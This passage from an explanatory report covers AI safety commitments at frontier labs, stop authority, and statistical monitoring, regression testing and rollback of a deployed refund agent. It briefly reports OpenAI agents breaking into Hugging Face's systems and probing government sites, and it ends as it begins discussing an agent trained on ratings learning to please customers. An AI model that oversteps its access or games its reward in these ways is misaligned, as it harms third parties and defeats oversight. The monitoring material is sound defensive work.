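Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was, by its own summary, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable. The summary made no exception for what competitors might do. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this general commitment, and version 3.4 promises a delay in only two situations.

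- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the research-automation threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good.

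The two promises leave a large gap, because neither applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless. That may well be the normal state of the industry. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that paused loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It replaced the old commitment with regular risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would impose the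 risk anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* discusses a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's caution, drawn up by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. One of them is that Anthropic abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei answered with a list of costly decisions, including a delay to a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

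The critics have the better argument about what a pledge is for. A company hardly needs one to pause when pausing is easy. The new terms stop applying when competition is closest, which is when a company is most tempted to skip a safeguard. Anthropic's argument still explains why a pause by one company might achieve little, but it is a better argument for a law that binds every company than for a weaker promise. Amodei now calls for such a law. Mathur reports that the legislation he outlines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would let regulators block the training or release of models with unacceptable risks. He still rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes that passage alongside calls for an outright ban on superintelligent AI.

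In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it also remains free to pause when no rule requires it. In November it postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, though no incident had prompted the delay. Eadicicco (2026) reports a pause in general releases as well, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These decisions count in Anthropic's favour, but outsiders cannot predict a voluntary pause or hold the company to one.

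Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, each with a public changelog. A deadline in such a policy is a weak constraint if the company can extend it after missing it. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It explained, reasonably, that hurrying makes the tests worse.

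### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI's framework has visibly affected at least one decision. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and recent tests of a model called Astra, that it could not rule out the Critical level. Acting when danger can't be ruled out is safer than waiting for proof, because a test can miss an ability that the model has. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating, the company's first, and described the stronger safeguards the rating required.

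OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is less clear about how good the safeguards must be. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman considered the 2025 version better organised than the previous one and welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But he found almost nothing on how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework was not much of a commitment. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may also lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

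After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began to rewrite the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by the end of November, but it has described some of its practices. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that the company paused training of its latest models in September and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

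In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before outside customers get it. A safety case could answer Stein-Perlman's objection if it stated how much confidence each safeguard deserves and what evidence would overturn the argument. Its value would still depend on a reviewer willing to reject it, and OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

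OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, covers how the company responds to incidents, assigns responsibility and approves changes. OpenAI (2026) says it describes how the company's practices fit legal requirements such as California's, while the Preparedness Framework covers practices that go further. The division matters because California can penalise a large developer for failing to follow the framework it publishes under state law. Anthropic has a similar compliance document, which Calvin criticises for having no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company.

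### Who should hold stop authority

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision on a risk report. The board and the trust learn of it afterwards. OpenAI's leadership decides on the advice of its own staff. In both companies, the people who can stop a release are also responsible for revenue, and stopping one may lose them customers and investors. The shop has the same conflict if its head of customer service, whose bonus depends on fast refunds, decides alone whether the agent keeps running.

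Employing safety staff doesn't resolve the conflict if management controls their jobs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if OpenAI is right, a team that management can dissolve is less independent than its title may suggest.

The obvious remedy is to give the authority to stop a system to people who do not profit from its release, as SR 11-7 did for American banks. A common objection is that these people know the system less well and take longer to reach. That is a good reason to let a shift leader stop the system without waiting for a distant risk department, but releases and restarts can usually wait for independent consent. The best division is probably the one in the refund entry, where people close to the system can stop it immediately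 and someone independent must approve its restart.

Outsiders can supply some of the independence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that AI companies admit *embedded evaluators*, independent experts who work inside the company. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (news agency ANI, September 2026). The November essay specifies that the evaluators should have access like an employee's, which would let them see test results and internal use that a published report leaves out.

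Embedded evaluators have access but no power to stop anything. Amodei's outline for a law would give that power to government agencies or licensed testing organisations. Until such a law exists, an embedded evaluator who finds a serious problem can only tell the company or, if the contract allows it, the public. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports would be a sensible model for those contracts. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, the trust must approve them, and they may publish their criticism if they leave out confidential information.

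Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). A board committee could be useful because it can overrule the chief executive. The value of an outside audit depends on what the auditor has to check. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures, but that review does not judge the results, so a company with undemanding procedures could pass such an audit every year.

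### The case for fewer rules

Every review and sign-off takes time, and most AI systems in a typical company will never endanger anyone. Burnham reports that Jennifer Jewer and Nadège Levallet of the MIT Center for Information Systems Research therefore recommend *minimum viable governance*, the least governance that still manages risk effectively and leaves the organisation able to take opportunities. They describe a ceiling, above which approvals become bottlenecks and staff turn to unauthorised tools, and a floor, below which nobody is accountable for what the AI decides.

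Their main practical suggestion is to build controls into the platform through which employees use AI. The platform would record every prompt and output, hide sensitive data and block policy violations. Reviewers could then spend their time on unusual cases instead of approving each use beforehand. They also want companies to write rules that can be changed or retired quickly, coordinate departments such as legal and procurement, and recognise that moving too slowly is also a risk.

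The evidence for speed comes from an earlier idea at the same centre, which was to replace detailed policies with a few basic principles. Organisations that were good at this took half as long over complex decisions and identified new opportunities at three times the rate of others. Because these are comparisons between companies, good management may explain both the skill in applying principles and the better results. The comparisons also don't show whether the faster companies had more or fewer failures.

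The approach suits systems whose mistakes are small and reversible, but not an agent that can delete a database. It also leaves open who may stop a system and who may restart it. A company has to decide this even if the rest of its policy fits on one page. A shop with forty harmless tools and one refund agent could give each tool a single line in the inventory and use the time saved to check the agent's 200 claims a day.

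## How a deployed system is measured

Checking 200 claims a day helps the shop only if its staff count the right thing, can tell whether each decision was correct, and know what error rate is too high. The work has six steps: choosing an outcome, logging what the agent does, obtaining correct answers for comparison, drawing a sample, computing an error rate and comparing it with the trigger. Good statistics cannot make up for a badly chosen outcome or an incomplete log.

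### From an outcome to a trigger

The outcome should be something the shop would pay to improve. Money paid on undeserved claims and the number of honest customers turned away are closer to what the shop cares about than claims closed per hour, which is easy to count but would be high for an agent that approved everything. Jönsson and colleagues advise teams to name such outcomes before they build anything, along with signs they can measure sooner and limits that must hold throughout. They cite a review that found most monitoring still concentrates on technical figures such as response time, accuracy and drift, and covers fairness, privacy and business results far less.

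A reviewer must be able to reconstruct each decision from the log. The log should record the customer's message, the order data the agent looked up, every use of a tool, the decision, and the version of the model and instructions. Without the version, the shop may see errors rise on Tuesday and be unable to connect them with Monday night's update. The amount paid should come from the payment system, because the agent's own account of what it did may be wrong.

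Obtaining correct answers to compare against usually takes the most work. A clerk decides each sampled claim again, preferably without knowing what the agent decided, and a second clerk repeats some of them. If the two clerks disagree on 3% of claims, the shop cannot measure an error rate of 1% with much confidence. In other businesses the answers come late. A lender, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Some errors also go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a sepsis-warning model, used in many hospitals, that failed to identify 67% of patients with sepsis. A hospital that reviewed only the model's alerts would not have found those patients.

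For the same reason, the shop should draw its sample at random from all decisions, not just from complaints. It may check large refunds more often than small ones if it weights the results to correct for this, counting a claim with a one-in-ten chance of selection as ten claims.

A monitor should compute results separately for each type of claim. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, simulated a mild drop in quality on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected the drop, even with a strong model grading 30% of the items, while one that tracked each topic separately could detect it on the same budget.

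Two errors in 200 claims is an error rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. One day's sample is therefore too small to distinguish an agent that errs in 1% of cases from one that errs in 2%. To detect a change of that size, the shop has to combine several days' results, which complicates the choice of trigger.

### Direct and indirect measures

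Reviewed errors, complaints and recorded losses measure harm directly, though some are more reliable than others. Customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a refund, but hardly anyone complains about receiving money they weren't owed, so the complaint count would have missed most of the shop's losses.

Indirect measures are cheaper and often faster because they don't require knowing the correct answers. A monitor for input drift compares today's claims with those from a period when the agent worked well. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) treats drift as an early warning that can lead to retraining, more data collection or human review. But claims change every January, when people return presents, and the agent may still handle them well. The monitor can also miss a real problem, which is worse. If the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14, customers may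 send the same claims as before, so the monitor would show nothing unusual even though the agent, still applying the old rule, decides many of them wrongly.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, demonstrated the false-alarm problem on data from a US survey of medical spending. They changed the mix of people in the data without making the model's predictions less reliable, and a standard monitor still raised an alarm. Their own monitor, which adjusts to mild shifts in the inputs, did not. In a separate simulation, their monitor did raise an alarm when the relationship between inputs and correct answers changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which deals with decisions whose correct answers arrive late, also argues that harmless shifts should not trigger costly interventions.

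The override rate, the share of the agent's decisions that staff reverse, can also mislead, because it falls both when the agent improves and when tired staff stop reading. The only way to tell the two apart is to independently check the decisions staff let through.

Unusual tool use is a more promising sign of trouble in agents, since a loop of repeated payment requests looks strange before anyone has reviewed a claim. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its monitors only on healthy runs, so they need no examples of failure, and raises an alarm as surprising behaviour accumulates. Such monitors can raise false alarms, for example when a new courier's tracking page makes an agent behave unusually but its refunds are still correct. They can also miss errors, such as an undeserved refund that a customer gets through ordinary steps by wording the request well.

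It makes sense to respond to an indirect measure with a larger review, and to halt the system only when there is direct evidence of harm or when logs are missing. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a similar range of responses to an alarm, from recalibration and auditing to suspending one feature.

### Using one model to grade another

Staff cannot read every claim, so many companies have a second model, often called an *LLM judge*, grade the first one's work. The judge receives the claim, the returns policy and the agent's decision, and marks the decision right or wrong. It can cover every case, but its own errors distort the result.

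Imagine a grader that catches 90% of wrong decisions and mistakenly marks 2% of correct ones as wrong. If the agent's true error rate is 1%, the grader reports

0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% ≈ 2.9%.

If the true rate doubles to 2%, the reported rate rises only to about 3.8%. The shop can undo the distortion if it knows how often the grader errs:

true rate = (reported rate − 2%) ÷ (90% − 2%).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a correction for grader bias and confidence intervals for the corrected estimate. It shows that if the grader is accurate enough, this estimate can be more precise than one from human labels alone.

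The grader's error rates have to be estimated from cases that people have labelled, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when there are few of these. If the shop tests the grader on 200 correct decisions and it wrongly flags five instead of four, the estimated false-flag rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. That one extra case lowers the agent's corrected error rate from 1% to 0.4%.

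Error rates measured on one set of cases may not apply to another. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* claims that its correction still works when the cases change, under an assumption about the grader that it describes as mild. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another, because a grader's errors can depend on the sequence of steps it reads. The first paper's assumption may be reasonable for short refund decisions of a familiar kind. For agents with long and varied runs, it is safer to keep sending a random sample to human auditors, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* recommends, though its protocol has not yet been tried with live graders. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) gives a method for doing this on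 a fixed budget. Several cheap graders score every case, and the program randomly selects cases for people to label, with a probability that can vary from case to case.

The grader may also change without notice when its supplier updates the model. If it begins to flag 3% of correct decisions instead of 2%, the reported rate rises to 3.9%, almost the same as if the agent's errors had doubled. To tell the two causes apart, Li has the current grader regularly rescore a fixed set of cases that people scored before monitoring began. Changes to the product cannot affect these cases, so if their scores change, the grader has changed.

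Li tried this on replayed data from two public collections, one of chatbot answers and one of summaries. With 200 fixed cases, one rescored after every five new items, the method detected a real switch of the grader to another Gemini model in all 60 runs on the answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. It never attributed this switch to the product, partly because the new grader was more lenient and the main monitor reacted only to falling scores. In the better test, which used a stricter scoring instruction, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in 110 of 120 runs on the answers and in all 120 on the summaries, at roughly two thirds of the cost of having the strong grader score everything.

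The precaution fails if the set of fixed cases is too small. In a simulation with only 50 fixed cases, one of which was rescored after every twenty items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 106 of 120 runs in which only the grader had changed. A company acting on that result would have rolled back a system that was working properly.

### Why a repeated test gives false alarms

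Suppose the shop has grown to 10,000 claims a day but can still check only 200. The error rate then rises from 1% to 2%, which adds 100 errors a day. How soon can the shop detect the rise?

An ordinary statistical test at the 5% level would raise an alarm at five or more errors in the day's sample, since a healthy agent produces that many on only about one day in 20. That rate is acceptable for a test run once, but a daily test gives a false alarm about every 20 days, and the chance of at least one in 20 days is roughly 64%. Staff who have investigated a few false alarms will take the next alarm less seriously.

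Testing more often raises the chance of a false alarm. Li tested the grader's scores at the 5% significance level after every new observation, which he describes as standard industry practice. When nothing had changed, this gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on the other.

### The likelihood ratio

A better method keeps a running figure, the *likelihood ratio*, and compares it with a limit that remains valid however often anyone checks. The figure starts at 1. For each reviewed claim, the shop divides the probability of the result at an error rate of 2% by its probability at 1%, then multiplies the running figure by the answer. A wrong decision multiplies the figure by 0.02 ÷ 0.01 = 2, and a correct one by 0.98 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.99. The shop raises an alarm when the figure reaches 20.

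While the error rate stays at 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 ÷ 0.99) = 1.

The ratio then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with €1, plays only fair games and cannot borrow. If he had more than a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching €20, he could plan to stop there and take home more than €1 on average, which is impossible in fair games. So without a change, the ratio has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the shop checks it after every claim for ten years. In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville published the general result that, for any limit *c*, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1/*c*. Statisticians call tests with this kind of guarantee *anytime-valid*.

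Once the error rate is 2%, the logarithm of the ratio grows on average by

0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln(0.98 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 0.0039

per reviewed claim. It has to reach ln 20, about 3.0, which takes about 765 claims on average. The true figure is slightly higher because the last error usually carries the ratio past 20. At 200 claims a day, about four days pass and about 400 extra errors occur before the alarm. If they are all wrong approvals of €40, they cost €16,000.

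The delay depends on the number of claims staff check, not the share. When the shop had 1,000 claims a day, the same sample would also have taken four days, but with only 40 extra errors. Staff would detect a larger change much sooner: a jump to 8% would take about 65 reviewed claims, less than a day's work.

### When the time of the change is unknown

The four-day figure applies if the shop started its calculation just when the agent got worse. In a healthy month the ratio falls, because most multipliers are slightly below 1, and after 30 days it is typically below one hundred-millionth. If the error rate then doubles, the ratio takes about four weeks to reach 20.

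The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM. It adds up the logarithms of the multipliers but never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + ln of the multiplier).

A long good record can then no longer hide a recent decline. But the shop gives up the permanent guarantee, because a CUSUM chart that runs long enough will give a false alarm. The shop can choose only the average time before that happens. The approximate figures below show the options for the refund agent, with 200 claims checked each day.

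| Rule for raising an alarm | Average time to a false alarm at 1% errors | Average delay after a rise to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more errors in one day | 19 days | 2.7 days |
| Six or more errors in one day | 62 days | 4.7 days |
| CUSUM, limit ln 20 | 34 days | 3 days |
| CUSUM, limit ln 200 | 13 months | 6 days |

The rule of six errors, which the shop's policy already uses, works quite well for large jumps, and a clerk can apply it without software. CUSUM is more useful for slow or small changes. A shop could easily run both.

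### What trials of sequential tests found

The likelihood ratio requires a guess at the new error rate, here 2%. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, avoid the guess with a betting test. After each case they multiply the running figure by

1 + stake × (loss − limit),

where the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, and the limit is the highest acceptable error rate. With a limit of 1% and a stake of about 1.01, this gives exactly the multipliers of the refund example. But the program can raise the stake as errors accumulate, as long as it uses only past results to do so.

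In a trial on image recognition, Timans and colleagues gradually mixed unfamiliar pictures into the stream. A plain running average followed the true error rate well but raised too many false alarms. The valid tests kept false alarms under control but took longer to react. On satellite pictures taken over several years, the betting test was the fastest that kept the false-alarm guarantee. It needs the correct answer for every case it uses, so the cost of labels matters a great deal.

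Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, tried to get more information from each human label. At every step they had one case labelled by a human and fifteen labelled by a model, and they used the human labels to correct the bias in the model's labels. They monitored a small language model while the questions became harder. Its average error passed the permitted limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, or at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 supplied the model labels. A monitor using only human labels raised one at about step 530. In a similar test on images, a monitor without any human labels never raised an alarm.

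Model labels saved some time, but even the better monitors were slow. One reason is that they tracked the average error since the start, so low early errors kept the average down when later errors rose. The default setting also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a trigger that may halt a business.

Prinster and colleagues detected changes faster with a *conformal* test, which ranks the size of the model's error on each new case against its errors on earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and the test accumulates evidence against that. On the medical spending data, it detected a harmful change after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for an older method that tracked the model's failures directly, with both allowed a 1% chance of a false alarm. It was also at least three times as fast on two other datasets. The models tested predict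 a number from a table of data, and Prinster and colleagues leave extending the test to agents for later work.

Such a test has two weaknesses. The first is that if new cases keep joining the comparison group, the group gradually fills with bad cases after a change, and further bad cases start to look normal. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) solves this by comparing every new case with a fixed group, while still limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm. The second weakness is harder to remove, because standard conformal tests assume that, without a change, the cases could have arrived in any order. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that this assumption can fail when the monitored scores depend on one another, and that a system that adapts itself in use can make the dependence stronger. A shop's refund agent might face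 this problem when one faulty kettle model leads to three hundred nearly identical claims in a week. Before relying on the stated false-alarm rate, the shop should replay the test on a few months of old data in which nothing went wrong.

Sequential tests can also monitor a single run of an agent. *E-valuator* (2025) introduced a method in which a second model scores the run after each step, and a likelihood ratio compares these scores with those of earlier successful and failed runs. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes the alarm limit as 1/α, where α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, so a 5% chance gives a limit of 20. Such monitoring could stop a failing run before it ends, which daily sampling cannot do.

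### Harms too rare for sampling

None of these methods helps much with a harm that is both rare and severe. If the refund agent handles 10,000 claims a day and sends one customer's bank details to another once in 100,000 claims, this happens about every ten days. Each case has a 2% chance of being among the 200 claims that staff check each day, so they would find the first one after about 500 days on average, by which time about 50 customers would have been affected.

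Finding no such cases in a sample is also weak evidence that they are rare. If staff check *n* claims and find none, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below one in 100,000, they would have to check 300,000 claims without finding a case, which takes more than four years. A more sophisticated statistical test would not help, because the sample contains almost no information about the harm.

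The shop needs *event triggers* instead, which are automatic checks that run on every action and respond to a single event. Software can look for two payments on one order, a refund above a set amount, a deleted record, or an account number sent to someone other than the account holder. One confirmed leak of bank details should halt the agent immediately, without anyone calculating a rate.

Exact rules like these rarely raise false alarms, but they catch only what someone thought of in advance. A trained detector can cover more, but it raises more false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless claims, staff receive 100 false flags a day, or a thousand for every real leak. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a detector can be good at ranking dangerous runs above harmless ones and still give no usable first alert when false alarms must be rare. Before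 buying a detector, the shop should ask how many real cases it catches at, say, five false flags a day.

When a check blocks irreversible actions before they run, the shop should also count the blocked attempts. If the agent tries to send bank details to the wrong person fifty times in a month, staff have enough cases to find the cause, even though no customer has yet been harmed.

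## How a deployed system is changed and rolled back

Once staff know why the refund agent makes mistakes, they have to decide what to change. Some changes take effect in seconds but only limit the damage. Others can remove the cause, but they take weeks and may introduce new faults.

### What can be changed

The table runs from the fastest change to the slowest, with typical times.

| Change | Takes effect in | What it can break | Who can make it |
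|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions, such as a spending limit | Seconds | Jobs in progress; valid claims above the limit have to wait | Deployer |
| Instructions | Minutes | Behaviour on cases that seem unrelated | Deployer; the developer controls any instructions of its own |
| Filters that block certain inputs or outputs | Minutes for a fixed rule, days for a trained filter | Legitimate cases that resemble bad ones | Either |
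| Retrieved data, such as the returns policy the agent looks up | Minutes to hours | Decisions that relied on the old text | Deployer |
| Model version | Minutes to switch, days or weeks to test | Almost anything, including the format of the output | Deployer, among the versions on offer |
| Retraining | Days to months | Almost anything, including earlier repairs | Developer; the deployer only with an open model or the supplier's help |

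When an agent makes mistakes, it usually makes sense to tighten its permissions before looking for the cause. A lower spending limit reduces how much each mistake can cost while engineers work on a repair, although it does not improve the agent's judgement.

Small changes to a system's instructions can make its work worse, even when they look harmless. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding agent, Claude Code, to make it less wordy. Together with other changes to the instructions, it made the agent write worse code, and Anthropic removed it four days later. InfoQ (2026) reports that the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality.

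Deployers are losing some of their access to retraining. OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs on its self-service retraining platform on 6 January 2027, even from active customers. Models that customers have already adapted will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on.

### Version control and repeated tests

To roll back the refund agent, the shop needs an exact record of the earlier version. A version includes the model, instructions, permissions, filters and returns policy, and staff should store these together under one version number. If they restore last week's instructions but keep this week's policy, they create a combination that nobody has tested.

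The shop should also keep its own copies of its instructions and evaluations. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that on 30 November it would close its services for storing instructions and running evaluations, which gave customers about six months to move.

Before each release, engineers rerun a fixed set of test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a compact set that covers the main tasks and earlier failures. A change to the model, the instructions, the search method or the documents should trigger a new run. The answers may be worded differently, as long as the new version makes no new factual errors and leaks no more data than the old one. The refund agent's set would include the wording that customers once used to get undeserved refunds, and the honest returns that lacked a courier scan.

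Testing each case once can mislead because the model's output varies. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) put 900 public test questions to three successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall was statistically significant. They found 202 such declines across all their comparisons. To simulate a company that tests each case once, they then drew one answer per model at random. The answer went from right to wrong in only 87 of the 202 declines, and about half of all the right-to-wrong changes came from questions that had not become reliably worse.

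Running every case fifty times would be expensive for a shop, but ten runs have an 89% chance of exposing a fault that appears in one run out of five. It is therefore worth repeating at least the cases where a mistake would be costly.

### Running a new version without effect

An organisation can run a new version on real claims before letting it decide any of them. In *shadow running*, the old version decides each claim, while the new one processes the same claim and only records what it would have done.

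This test is very efficient for the refund agent. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 claims a day, and the old version gets 1% of them wrong and the new version 2%. The agent either approves or refuses each claim, so whenever the two versions disagree, one of them is wrong. If their errors fall on different claims, they disagree on 300 a day. If staff use their usual 200 reviews on these disagreements, they will find the new version wrong in about 133. That is far more than the 100 they would expect if the versions were equally good, so they can reject the new version after one day, before it has decided any claims.

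In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested new versions of a simulated robot arm's skills, first in isolation and then by shadow running. Shadow running found 40% of the faults detected, including a tendency to retry too often that the isolated tests had missed completely. The researchers had planted the faults, so the percentage may be quite different for a refund agent.

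Shadow running can't show how people respond to the new version, because they never receive its output, such as a message requesting a photograph from a customer.

### Staged release and automatic rollback

For that reason, the new version should start with a small share of real cases. Suppose it has a fault that appears only when customers answer its questions and that raises the error rate from 1% to 2%. At 200 reviews a day, the likelihood-ratio test takes about four days to detect the increase. The damage until then depends on how many claims the new version decides.

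| | Release to 5% of claims | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Claims per day | 500 | 10,000 |
| Decisions in four days | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Extra errors | 20 | 400 |
| Cost if all are wrong approvals of €40 | €800 | €16,000 |

This works only if staff spend all 200 reviews on the new version. If they keep sampling from all claims, only about ten reviews a day will cover the new version, and detection will take some 76 days. By then the new version will have decided about 38,000 claims and made some 380 extra errors, nearly as many as after a full release. Moving all the reviews to the new version leaves the old one without random checks for a few days, so the automatic checks on single events have to keep running for every claim.

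The software should choose at random which customers get the new version, and keep each customer on the same version. Otherwise, someone whose claim is refused could resubmit it until it reaches the more lenient version. Employees are convenient first users, but they may not use the product as customers do. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's staff missed the problems in Claude Code partly because they were using different builds from customers.

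The likelihood ratio can also control the release. When it reaches 20, the software sends all new claims back to the old version without waiting for a meeting. A false alarm only delays an update, so this trigger can be more sensitive than one that halts the whole service. When the ratio falls to 1/20, the shop has similarly strong evidence for the new version and can extend it to more customers. At an error rate of 1%, the ratio takes about 960 reviews, or five days, to fall that far.

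A small release is weak protection against rare harms. If a system leaks bank details in one of every 100,000 claims on average, there is only about a 2% chance of seeing a leak in the first 2,000 claims.

### When the supplier changes the model

Most deployers rent their model from a developer, which can change or withdraw it. A deployer can usually choose between a *pinned* version, which has a fixed name, and a moving name, which refers to whichever version the developer currently considers best. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) describes one moving name, "chat-latest", which the company last updated on 24 November and does not recommend for production use. An agent that relies on a moving name can change overnight without the deployer touching it.

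Pinning prevents most surprises of this kind, but not all. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), Anthropic changed the software that runs its models in August 2025, and the quality of some answers from Claude Opus 4.1 fell for 56.5 hours, although the model's version number stayed the same. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote correctly one day and with a security flaw the next, and suggests that the supplier had changed something without announcing it. In so small a test, the difference could just as plausibly be due to chance. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends *canary* cases, a few fixed inputs whose answers reveal a change in the model's characteristic behaviour, which the shop could run every morning.

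Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and sometimes only two weeks for previews. It may retire a model sooner for safety or legal reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for public models. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. After that date, requests to the model will fail. A shop that uses the model and sells mostly at Christmas would have to test a replacement in its busiest weeks.

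The replacement may be better on average and still worse at the shop's own work. In every comparison that Xu and Wu made between two models, answers to some questions improved and answers to others got worse. Even when the average score rose, answers to between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions got reliably worse. These shares may be higher than in ordinary work, because Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models still had room to change.

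Changing the model can also disrupt a program that reads the agent's output. On a test of following instructions, the move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict scoring but by only 0.04 points when small deviations in format didn't count. A payment system might reject a refund because of a deviation that a clerk would hardly notice.

Instructions written for one model can also work poorly with its successor. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked models to grade how well a passage answers a search query. With unchanged instructions, moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 56% to 36% on one dataset and from 60% to 39% on another. With different instructions, built around a detailed rubric, the same move slightly increased agreement. Smaller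 updates did less harm. Only 2.3% of the judgements went from right to wrong between two consecutive Gemini Flash versions.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a measure, such as the new model's confidence, that predicts which cases an update will break, and found none that worked for every task and update. It also tried sending suspicious cases back to the old model, but only as a proof of concept, and a deployer could do this only until the supplier retired that model. There is no good substitute for testing the replacement on the deployer's own cases as soon as the supplier announces the retirement. *AI Assurance* (2026) adds that a single customer query may pass through several model calls, for instance to check its safety, find its topic and format the answer, and that the deployer has to retest each of them.

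### Systems that learn to please

Some changes happen because the system learns from its own results. Suppose the shop retrains its agent on customer ratings, and customers give five stars for a refund and two for a refusal, whether or not they deserved the money. If 80% of claims are valid, an agent that decides every claim correctly averages

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 stars.

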